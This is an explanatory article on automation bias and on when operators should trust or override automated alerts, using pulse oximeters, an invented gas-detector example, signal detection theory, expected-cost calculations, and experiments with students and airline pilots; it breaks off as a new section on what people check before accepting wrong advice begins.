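# Trusting or overriding automated alerts: human judgement and automation bias in high-stakes work

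## What is an operator asked to do when an automated alert sounds?

An automated alert is a signal from a machine that something dangerous is happening or about to happen. Smoke detectors, aircraft collision-warning systems, reactor control rooms, missile-warning satellites and hospital monitors all produce them. In these settings, "alert", "alarm" and "warning" mean much the same thing. Often a person, whom researchers call the operator, decides how to respond. The operator can make a mistake by acting when there is no danger or by dismissing the alert when the danger is real. Most research on this choice belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

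### From sensor to action

The pulse oximeter, a clip that fits on a patient's finger, is a simple case. It shines light through the finger to a detector. Blood absorbs different amounts of light depending on how much oxygen it carries, so a processor can calculate the oxygen saturation, which is 95 to 100 per cent in a healthy person. According to a tutorial by the WFSA, the world federation of anaesthesia societies, the low-oxygen alarm usually sounds when saturation falls below 90 per cent.

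When the alarm sounds, the monitor has taken a measurement, made a calculation and compared the result with a fixed threshold. The person at the bedside then has to work out what the sound means. The patient may have stopped breathing properly, or a tube may have come loose. The patient may also be shivering, or a bright theatre lamp may be shining on the probe. BACCN's *What to do if the SpO2 monitor alarms*, a checklist for staff outside critical care, starts with the monitor and the probe, then moves to the oxygen supply and the ventilator, including whether the ventilator is also alarming. It also covers the position of the breathing tube and a test of arterial blood. A ventilator alarm or a blood result is evidence from another source, and comparing an alert with such evidence before acting on it is a cross-check.

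Anaesthetists have little time to respond, because the blood holds only about three minutes' worth of oxygen if the lungs stop taking it up. The WFSA tutorial tells them to treat a saturation of 90 per cent or less as an emergency, but to rely on clinical judgement rather than the machine if they doubt a reading. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they can conflict. The tutorial notes that blue lips, the visible sign of low oxygen, are hard to see until saturation is below 90 per cent, and harder still in poor light or on dark skin, which is why hospitals use oximeters. Because a patient with low oxygen can look well, clinical judgement has to mean a quick check of the probe, the tube and the breathing.

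### The threshold

The simplest alarm systems are binary. They sound when a measurement leaves a set range and otherwise stay silent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) explains that no such system is perfectly reliable, because sensors have technical limits and their data are noisy. An alarm can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is (a miss). A pulse oximeter can do both. If its clip slips off the finger, the "no pulse" alarm can sound even though the patient is well. After smoke inhalation, carbon monoxide turns the haemoglobin bright red, and the device may show an oxygen saturation of 100 per cent while the patient is dangerously short of oxygen.

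Better engineering can make both errors rarer, but moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Readings from safe patients overlap with readings from patients in trouble. For example, a safe patient who moves a hand may produce a reading of 88, while a patient who is starting to deteriorate may still be at 91. Wherever the designer sets the threshold, some readings fall on the wrong side of it. A more cautious threshold catches more of the patients in trouble but sets off more false alarms for safe ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such problems, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the system separates danger from normality, from the response criterion, which is where the threshold lies.

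Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, randomly assigned 647 recovery-room patients to an alarm limit of either 90 or 85 per cent. The higher limit produced 1,007 alarms, of which 33 per cent were false, and the lower limit produced 395, of which 28 per cent were false. The lower limit therefore removed about two thirds of the false alarms, but also more than half of the true ones. Oxygen saturation was 90 per cent or less for over a minute in 11 per cent of patients under the higher limit and 20 per cent under the lower one. For saturation of 85 per cent or less, the figures were 2 and 6 per cent. The researchers advised against 85 per cent as a routine setting.

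They also calculated that a 15-second delay between the drop in saturation and the alarm would have cut alarms at the higher limit by 60 per cent, about as much as the lower limit did. Because such a delay uses extra information, how long the drop lasts, it may improve the trade-off instead of merely shifting it. But the study calculated this reduction from recorded data and did not test the delay on patients. Every true alarm would also have come 15 seconds later.

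Designers who fear misses tend to choose a cautious threshold and accept many false alarms, because a miss may lead to a death, while a false alarm only sends a nurse on a short walk. By that reasoning, dozens of false alarms are acceptable if they prevent one miss. But most dangers are rare, which makes the burden of false alarms larger than it seems. When the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs in the situations the system monitors, is low, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Its predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is then small. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, wrote that designers often fail to consider the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

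Each false alarm takes the nurse a short walk, and after answering many of them a person may respond differently to the next alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of warnings to pilots, cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is relatively low. A threshold that seems safest in theory can therefore make the person and machine together less safe.

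### The four outcomes

An operator who hears an alert can act on it at once, ignore it, or cross-check it before deciding. Cross-checking takes time away from other work and is impossible with some alerts. Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a smoke detector in a remote place and an icing alert in flight, where the operator has little to go on except the alert. The operator ultimately either follows the alert or overrides it by deciding not to do what it calls for. Overriding also includes undoing what an automatic system has already done, such as restarting a machine that has shut itself down.

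| | The danger is real | The danger is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows the alert** | A driver hears the parking sensor and brakes just short of a low post behind the car. | A family leaves the house at night because steam from the shower has set off the smoke detector. |
| **The operator overrides the alert** | A driver blames the tyre-pressure light on a bad sensor and has a blowout on the motorway. | A cook hears the smoke detector, sees that the toast has burnt, and opens a window. |

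The table classifies results, but a good decision can have a bad result. The family on the pavement may have done the right thing, since they could not tell steam from fire and going outside was little trouble. The driver who thought the sensor was faulty would have made a poor decision even if the tyre had held, because checking it would have taken a minute.

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves, and make errors as a result. It covers the top right-hand cell of the table and a case the table omits, in which the machine gives no alert and the person misses the problem. The psychologist Linda Skitka defines an error for each case in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of work with Kathleen Mosier. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against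 other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

Following a false alert is a commission error only if evidence against the alert was available. If the family had no way to check for a fire, their evacuation resulted from the detector's threshold and was not a sign of bias. It would more plausibly be a commission error if one of them had just walked out of a bathroom full of steam, which could have set off the detector.

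### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two habits that operators show over many alerts. Compliance is acting when the system sounds an alert, and reliance is taking no action while it is silent. A nurse who goes to the bed every time the oximeter sounds shows high compliance, and one who never looks in unless it sounds shows high reliance. Meyer expected false alarms to reduce mainly compliance and misses to reduce mainly reliance. Some experiments support him, but in others false alarms reduced both, perhaps because people had lost confidence in the whole device.

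Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An operator who seldom checks a nearly perfect system may be using their attention well, so an investigator has to know how often someone should have checked before calling that person complacent. Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single model for both.

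The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance in which people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms. Hospital staff call a similar problem alarm fatigue, in which people respond less when they face many alarms. Neither term implies that the operator is foolish. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators learn the rough predictive value of alerts from experience, because they find out which alerts were true, but that they can't see technical properties such as the share of dangers the system detects. Someone who has seen nine in ten alarms come to nothing has correctly learned that most are false, but a patient may still need help when the next alarm sounds.

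### Approval and veto

In the examples so far, nothing happens until a person acts. The formal version of this arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, requires a person to approve the machine's output before it takes effect. In the other common arrangement, the machine acts by itself and the person can only veto the action, either before a deadline or while it is under way.

Systems that need an operator's approval differ from those that give the operator only a veto in what happens when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are busy, confused or out of the room. If the system needs approval, it takes no action, so a false alert does no harm but a real danger goes unaddressed. If the operator has only a veto, the system responds whether the alert is true or false, and a false one can set off a needless shutdown.

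How quickly a failure develops often determines whether the response can be left to the operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a manual shutdown is adequate if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

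*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes decision algorithms as brittle, because their designers cannot allow for every condition that will arise, and the advice may be wrong in conditions they did not plan for. That is a good reason to have a person check the advice, but the check adds very little if the operator approves every recommendation within a second.

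### Where the ideas came from

Bainbridge's paper is the usual starting point for this doubt about human checking. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away, but they leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

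Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and after a long period of smooth running the operator probably will not. Managers can require operators to keep a written log of the instruments, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A person also cannot follow in real time the decisions of a computer that works faster and with more variables than any person could.

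Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator. The operator also needs a mental picture of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. Something is probably wrong with the process as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual but may have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She reported no experiment of her own, and her argument applies best to plants where operators do little except monitor. She noted that operators get plenty of practice during normal work where alarms are frequent.

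Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the later vocabulary. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They defined disuse as neglecting or underusing automation, and named false alarms as a common cause. They used abuse to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can lead operators into either misuse or disuse, so an operator's error may begin with a design decision made years earlier. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues adopted the terms misuse and disuse in a 2001 US Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use*, and noted that research had found people often underuse automated aids as well as rely on them too much.

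Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, when airlines and their regulators were automating cockpits to reduce human error. They were concerned that the new aids would replace some errors with others. In one of their experiments, students with an imperfect monitoring aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students with no aid, although the aided students did better overall. The term has since spread to artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to both individuals and organisations that favour a system's output despite contradictory information, and looks for causes in the user, the technical design and the organisation.

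## When is it right to trust an alert, and when to override it?

Whether to trust or override an alert depends on how likely the danger is once the alert has sounded, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A short calculation combines the two. If ignoring a real danger would do much more harm than responding to a false alarm, it can be right to obey an alert that is probably false. For the same reason, an operator whose overrides are correct 95 times in 100 can still be doing harm.

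### How likely is the danger?

In an invented example, a factory has a gas leak in 1 of every 1,000 shifts. Its gas detector sounds in 99 per cent of the shifts with a leak and in 1 per cent of the shifts without one. Over 100,000 shifts, it sounds in 99 of the 100 shifts with a leak and in 999 of the 99,900 without one. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, a predictive value of about 9 per cent.

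Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of danger before the alert, here 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. The detector is 99 times more likely to sound when there is a leak, so the ratio is 99. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. Silence is equally strong evidence in the other direction, since it is 99 times more likely in a safe shift than in one with a leak. Silence leaves far less doubt than an alarm only because leaks are rare. In 100,000 shifts, the detector is silent about 99,000 times and misses one leak on average, so the chance of a leak when it is silent is about 1 in 99,000.

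Even a very strict threshold often fails to remove this effect of a low base rate (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995). Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, calculated that only a small proportion of warnings in cars would precede a real collision. Face recognition has the same problem. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a system in Wales that flagged 2,470 people as possible criminals, 2,297 of them wrongly. About 7 per cent of its alerts were true, close to the figure for the invented gas detector.

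### What each mistake costs

A predictive value of 9 per cent does not settle what the staff should do. Let F be the cost of acting needlessly, which here means an evacuation and some lost production. Let M be the cost of failing to act on a real danger, which here means people left in a room filling with gas. If the probability of a leak is p, evacuating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and staying has an expected cost of p × M. Evacuating is the cheaper choice when

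p > F / (F + M)

If M is 100 times F, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The alert has raised the probability to 9 per cent, so the staff should leave, although ten out of eleven evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. Over 100,000 shifts, the total loss is 999F if staff evacuate at every alert and 9,900F if they ignore every alert.

If the gas is harmless and a leak costs the same as a stoppage, M equals F and the threshold is 50 per cent, so the staff should carry on working. Evacuating at every alert still costs 999F, but ignoring them all now costs only 99F. The detector and its error rates are the same in both cases, so knowing an alert's accuracy is not enough to decide whether to act on it.

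### The value of a cross-check

Now suppose the staff can read a pressure gauge on the gas pipe. The pressure is normal in 80 per cent of safe shifts and in 4 per cent of shifts with a leak, so a normal reading is 20 times as likely when there is no leak. It therefore reduces the odds of a leak from about 1 to 10 to about 1 to 200. The probability is then 0.5 per cent, below the 1 per cent threshold, so the staff should override the alert. A low reading is 4.8 times as likely when there is a leak, and raises the probability to 32 per cent.

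| Evidence in the invented example | Probability of a leak | If M = 100F | If M = F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | Carry on | Carry on |
| Alert | 9% | Evacuate | Carry on |
| Alert, then normal pressure | 0.5% | Carry on | Carry on |
| Alert, then low pressure | 32% | Evacuate | Carry on |
| Alert, then an alert from an equally good independent detector | 91% | Evacuate | Evacuate |

The right-hand column shows that reading the gauge is a waste of time when M equals F, because neither reading would change the decision. A check can be useful only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

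The last row of the table assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show how to update on two pieces of data by multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. This is valid only if the two pieces of evidence do not share causes of error. Suppose the staff reset the gas detector and it sounds again. If solvent vapour set it off the first time, the vapour is still there and will nearly always set it off again. Say the detector repeats its alert in 98 per cent of false alarms and 99.9 per cent of real leaks. The second alert then has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 and raises the probability of a leak only from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent. A second alert from an independent detector would have raised it to 91 per cent. A repeated reading can rule out a momentary glitch, but it provides almost no evidence about whether there is a persistent fault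 or source of interference.

### Checking against a deadline

If reading the gauge is free and there is plenty of time, the staff should always read it first when M is 100F. Reading it prevents 799 of the 999 needless evacuations, but gives false reassurance in about four of the 99 real leaks, at a cost of 100F each. The total cost falls from 999F to about 596F, a saving of 403F, or 0.37F per alert. If each reading costs more than 0.37F, the staff should evacuate without looking.

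Delay is often the biggest drawback of checking an alert. Suppose reading the gauge takes five minutes, and the gas sometimes ignites within that time. The gauge correctly shows low pressure in about 95 of the 99 leaks, but the evacuation now starts five minutes late. Each evacuation that comes too late means a loss of 100F, so just over four of them cancel the check's 403F benefit. Checking therefore does more harm than good if the delay makes the evacuation too late in more than about 4 per cent of those 95 leaks. Where staff can easily reverse an evacuation, they can avoid this problem by leaving first and reading the gauge from outside.

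Wickens and Colcombe, in their study of cockpit traffic warnings, noted that waiting also has a benefit, because information about a possible conflict becomes more reliable the longer the pilot delays a response. Designers face a similar trade-off when they decide how early a warning should sound, as Jones describes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT thesis on collision warnings. An early warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may have erred or the hazard may disappear before the car gets there.

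Schuler's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives a general rule, based on a proposal by Yang, for when to follow, ignore or cross-check an alert. The rule assumes that a check carries a fixed penalty C and always reveals the truth. Checking is the best choice when the alert's predictive value lies between C/M and 1 − C/F. Below that range, the alert is too likely to be false to be worth checking, and above it, the operator may as well act at once. As C rises, the range narrows and eventually disappears.

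In Schuler's experiment, 125 students each completed 100 ten-second trials in which they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an imperfect aid warned them of threats. They could check an alert by switching to another screen, where four images always showed whether there was a threat, but they could not track the circle while they looked. A correct answer on the threat earned at most 5 points, and trials with a check scored on average 3.97 fewer points for tracking. Schuler calculated that checking was never worthwhile, and that students should have followed every alert if more than half were true and ignored every alert if fewer were. In the last quarter of the trials, they still checked between 40 and 65 per cent of alerts, depending on the group.

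Students in four of the five groups did learn, and the rate at which they followed alerts without checking moved towards the optimum as the trials went on. In the group with a predictive value of 46 per cent, just below the break-even point, the rate moved away from the optimum. The estimate of 3.97 points is uncertain, because it compares trials in which students chose to check with trials in which they did not, and those who checked more may have been worse at tracking. Students who missed a threat failed to earn points but did not lose any, so the result does not carry over to work where missing a threat can kill someone.

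Schuler also pooled data from 22 earlier studies in which people did two tasks at once. As the predictive value of alerts rose, people more often followed them without checking and less often checked them. The two trends crossed at a predictive value of around 70 per cent, which Schuler took as a sign that people check appropriately. However, the data on checking came from only three articles, and the correct crossing point depends on the costs. When M is 100F and a check causes delay, it is right to act at once on alerts with a predictive value far below 70 per cent.

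### When overriding pays

The same reasoning gives a test for a record of overrides. Each override of a false alert saves F, and each override of a true one costs M. Overriding pays only if the share of overridden alerts that are false is greater than

M / (F + M)

If M is 100F, the threshold is 100/101, so more than about 99 per cent of the overridden alerts must be false. An operator who overrides 100 alerts and is right about 95 of them saves 95F but loses 500F on the other five. Overriding at random falls short of the threshold because only 91 per cent of the alerts are false, but overriding after a normal gauge reading meets it because 99.5 per cent of those alerts are false. If M equals F, more than half of the overridden alerts must be false, and the main concern is obeying too many alerts. An operator who evacuates at every alert then carries out about ten needless evacuations for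 every leak caught.

Operators can rarely tell from their own experience whether they pass the stricter test. If 1 in 100 of the alerts they override is true, they still have about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 overrides in a row without encountering a real danger. Someone with 50 successful overrides has therefore learnt very little about whether the policy is safe. An organisation can learn more by pooling the records of many operators, provided that someone finds out afterwards which of the overridden alerts were true.

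### Fixed rules and broken legs

An organisation can do this calculation in advance and tell staff to evacuate whenever the detector sounds. The main argument for such a rule is that nobody has to estimate probabilities in the few seconds after an alert. The rule also guards against the temptation to ignore the alarm, which is natural for operators who experience the disruption of every needless evacuation and may never see a real leak. It also lets people predict what others will do, which is part of the case for requiring flight crews to obey collision advisories.

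The argument for discretion is that a person may know something the rule leaves out. The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared statistical formulas with expert judgement in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the 90 per cent. The formula may still be excellent, because broken legs are so rare that its makers had no reason to include them.

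In nearly all the comparisons Meehl collected, the formula did at least as well as the experts, and he thought people should overrule formulas very rarely. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to do so because it is easy to verify, it will almost certainly keep someone from going to the cinema, and the formula does not already include it.

In the gas detector example, when M is 100F, an override needs evidence that cuts the odds of a leak from 1:10 to below 1:100. That evidence must be about ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real leak. Suppose the operator knows that painters are at work and that their solvent can set off the detector. If painters are present in half of all false alarms but only 1 per cent of leaks, their presence is 50 times as likely in a false alarm, and the operator should override. But painters may also knock pipes loose. If they are present in 10 per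 cent of leaks, the ratio is only 5, the probability of a leak is about 2 per cent, and the staff should leave. The operator sees the same painters in both cases and could easily mistake the second for a broken leg.

"This detector is always going off" is a worse reason to override an alert. The 9 per cent already accounts for those false alarms, so an operator who lowers the estimate further because of them counts the same evidence twice. If the organisation can foresee an exception, it can write it into the rule, for example by telling staff to evacuate unless the gauge reads normal. Staff then use their discretion only for facts that nobody foresaw.

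### How well the operator tells true from false

Discretion beats a fixed rule only if operators can tell which alerts are false. That is a different matter from how often they follow alerts, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, devised a way to measure the two separately. They study people who receive a recommendation from an AI system and make the final decision. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. (This is broader than Meyer's "reliance", which covers only a silent system.)

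Their method compares a person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always chooses the recommendation with the higher expected score. It also calculates the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if they had to follow the AI as often as the person did. The gap between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the second ideal score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

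The gas detector example shows how large the discrimination loss can be. Staff who use the gauge override about 803 of the 1,098 alerts, at a total cost of 596F. If they overrode 803 alerts at random, they would ignore about 72 real leaks and the cost would be around 7,500F. They would still be following the right proportion of alerts, so a campaign to make them trust the detector more or less would not help them tell real leaks from false alarms.

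Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Bansal's team had suspected this overreliance of cancelling out the benefit of explanations. Most of the lost performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants as well. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or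 no, which is a reason to keep the estimate of danger separate from the decision about what to do.

The main estimates in this reanalysis assume that the ideal decision-maker knows how each case in the data would turn out, so they overstate the performance anyone could reach. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. None of the three tasks involved a rare danger or a deadline.

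### Two detectors in series

An operator who examines alerts is also a detector, and can also miss real events and raise false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the machine and the person as two detectors in series, where the machine screens the data and the person examines what it flags. In the invented example, the gas detector catches 99 per cent of leaks and the staff, using their gauge, confirm 96 per cent of those, so together they catch 95 per cent. Needless evacuations fall from 1 per cent of safe shifts with the detector alone to 0.2 per cent with both.

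Engineers usually set the machine's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the person and machine together, because the threshold also affects how the person works. Suppose the engineers lower the threshold until the gas detector catches 99.9 per cent of leaks and sounds in 5 per cent of safe shifts. The number of alerts per 100,000 shifts rises from about 1,100 to 5,100, and only 2 per cent are true. If the staff now read the gauge in a hurry and confirm only 90 per cent of the real leaks, the pair catches 90 per cent instead of 95, and the factory is less safe.

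The experiments by Wickens and Colcombe seem to show the opposite. Student pilots were better at both detecting conflicts and doing a simultaneous tracking task when their aid produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each. But more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so even the aid with more false alarms was right in 42 of its 58 alerts, or 72 per cent. The result supports a cautious threshold where danger is common, but doesn't show what happens when nearly all alerts are false.

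### Where the calculation is weak

The base rate is often the least certain number in the calculation and can matter the most. In an example from the statistics magazine CHANCE, a 99 per cent accurate terrorist detector screens 300 million people, 3,000 of whom are terrorists. About one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a terrorist. If there were 30,000 terrorists, it would be about one in 100. For the gas detector with M at 100F, the staff should evacuate on the alert alone only if the base rate is above about 1 in 9,900 shifts. It would take about 30,000 shifts without a leak to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

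For an event that has never happened, such as a nuclear missile attack, past records give only an upper limit on the base rate, and nobody can measure how often the system would detect a real one. The operator has to reason about what a real attack would look like, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he doubted a warning that showed only a few missiles. The likelihood ratio then depends on a theory about the enemy that may be wrong. It is still useful to calculate how rare the danger would have to be for an override to be right. People who cannot agree on a base rate may agree that it is far above that figure, or far below it.

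The same approach helps when people disagree about how harmful each error would be. In the gas example, evacuating on an unchecked alert is right if M is more than about 10 times F, and evacuating despite a normal gauge reading is right only if M is more than about 200 times F. A safety officer who puts the ratio at 150 and a production manager who puts it at 20 should both evacuate on the unchecked alert and stay if the gauge reads normal. F is harder to estimate than it looks, because it should include the possibility that a needless evacuation makes people slower to respond next time. When a needless response would be a catastrophe, as with a nuclear counter-attack, F may be as large as M, and a huge M no longer justifies acting on a small probability.

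Evidence may also be less independent than it looks. The gauge and the detector might share a power supply, or the same technician may have calibrated both badly. An operator who has just heard an alert may read an ambiguous gauge as low. If a normal reading is only 8 times likelier when there is no leak, rather than 20 times, the probability of a leak after the check is 1.2 per cent, and the staff are wrong to stay. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by treating the information that reaches the machine and the person as partly correlated.

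Finally, the calculation assumes that the danger is either present or absent. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that signal detection theory treats these as two categories that never overlap. A patient whose oxygen saturation is drifting down from 94 to 91 per cent does not fit neatly into either. Responses also come in degrees. A nurse can raise the oxygen flow, and a driver can ease off the accelerator, with far less disruption than a full emergency response would cause. Each partial response has its own F and a lower threshold, so it can be right to slow the car on evidence that would not justify braking hard.

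## Why do people follow alerts that are wrong?

Obeying an alert that turns out to be false is often the right decision, as the gas detector example showed. It needs explaining only when the person had good evidence against the alert. Psychologists create that situation in the lab by giving people a warning system that is usually right and instruments that are always right, then making the two disagree.

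### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report describes it in detail. Eighty students each worked alone at a computer that simulated some of the work of flying an airliner. Their most demanding task was keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. These events happened 100 times in about 67 minutes, or about once every 40 seconds.

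Half of the students had an automated aid, an on-screen panel that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and in six other cases it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent. Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65 per cent. Only one of the 39 students in the analysis obeyed none of them, and nine obeyed all six. When the researchers repeated the task with 144 other students, some of them working in pairs, the average was 3.25 false directives obeyed out of six.

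These students guessed that 82 per cent of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was about 94 per cent. They still obeyed most of the wrong ones, so too much faith in the aid does not readily explain why they did. Distrust may have given some protection, since students who thought the aid gave more false directives made fewer errors of both kinds. (The report's own summary reverses this relationship.)

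The scoring affects how to read the 41 and 3 per cent. On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even if it was the wrong button, and the unaided students caught 97 per cent. On the 88 ordinary events, where the response had to be correct, they managed only 82 per cent. If the six events were typical, the unaided students noticed nearly everything but sometimes pressed the wrong button. The aid would then have helped mainly by telling people what to do, while making them less likely to notice events themselves.

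### Pilots and a false engine fire

Professionals might be more careful than students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a test of airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that shows engine data and warnings falsely indicated an engine fire.

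As the pilots prepared for the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of the pilots still shut the engine down in response to the false message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Pilots who sincerely recall a second sign of fire will report that they cross-checked the fire warning. An investigator who has only their account, and no recording of the instruments, could easily conclude that the warning had been well supported.

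The experimenters made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable causes pilots to check, since careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

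A test cannot show how many pilots would have shut down an engine without the false message if every pilot receives it. An earlier simulator study, which Mosier led in 1992, compared crews who received wrong automated advice with crews who used a paper checklist. Aviation Today reports that 75 per cent of crews shut down an engine when an automatic system sensed the problem for them, against 25 per cent of those with the checklist.

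### Shortcuts, shared responsibility and attention

Skitka told Aviation Today that people follow wrong alerts partly because they like to take short cuts. Checking takes effort, and when an aid is nearly always right, it is convenient to rely on its output instead of looking. Her group also drew on research on teams, where people often work less hard because others share the task. Skitka's report cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone. An operator may treat an automated aid as another member of the team and likewise make less effort.

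The students' answers fit this idea. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and around 0.6 for commissions. But they answered after the task, and someone who had just relied on the aid to monitor the gauges and map would naturally agree, whatever their reason for relying on it.

People may also defer to computers because they think computers know more than they do. The students' low opinion of their aid counts against this explanation, at least in its simple form. Aviation Today offers a version that fits pilots better, in which those who have not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before they doubt the machine.

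Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review proposed a single model of complacency and automation bias in which attention plays the main role. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and a task that a reliable aid already covers naturally gets less of it. Each time the operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping it seems justified, so the operator may check a little less the next time. When the aid fails, the operator starts to check more again. The size of these changes depends on the person, the workload and the system. In this model, omission and commission errors can both happen because the operator has stopped looking at the instruments.

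Skitka's experiment raises a difficulty for the model. If the aid freed attention, the students should have had more of it for the joystick task, but the aided group tracked the target no better than the unaided group. The aided students also found the session no easier and reported putting in just as much effort.

Modern cockpits also make false warnings hard to spot. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) contrasts early pilots, who judged height and weather by sight and feel, with modern pilots, who spend most of a flight looking at displays. Modern pilots have to judge whether the readings agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. This takes deliberate reasoning, because the information is layered and the same number can mean different things in different modes. Mosier thinks many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits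 are failures to notice a reading that does not fit the rest.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg after its pilots selected the wrong descent mode. Investigators believe the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode they had selected, the setting "-33" made the aircraft descend at 3,300 feet per minute, and it flew into a mountain. No false alert was involved, but the pilots' displays showed evidence of the mistake throughout the descent.

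### What people look at before they accept wrong advice

The two explanations differ on whether people check the instruments. If operators take a shortcut, they should follow the aid without checking. If they defer to it as an authority, they should see the contrary evidence but disregard it. Skitka's group recorded which buttons the students pressed, and that data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

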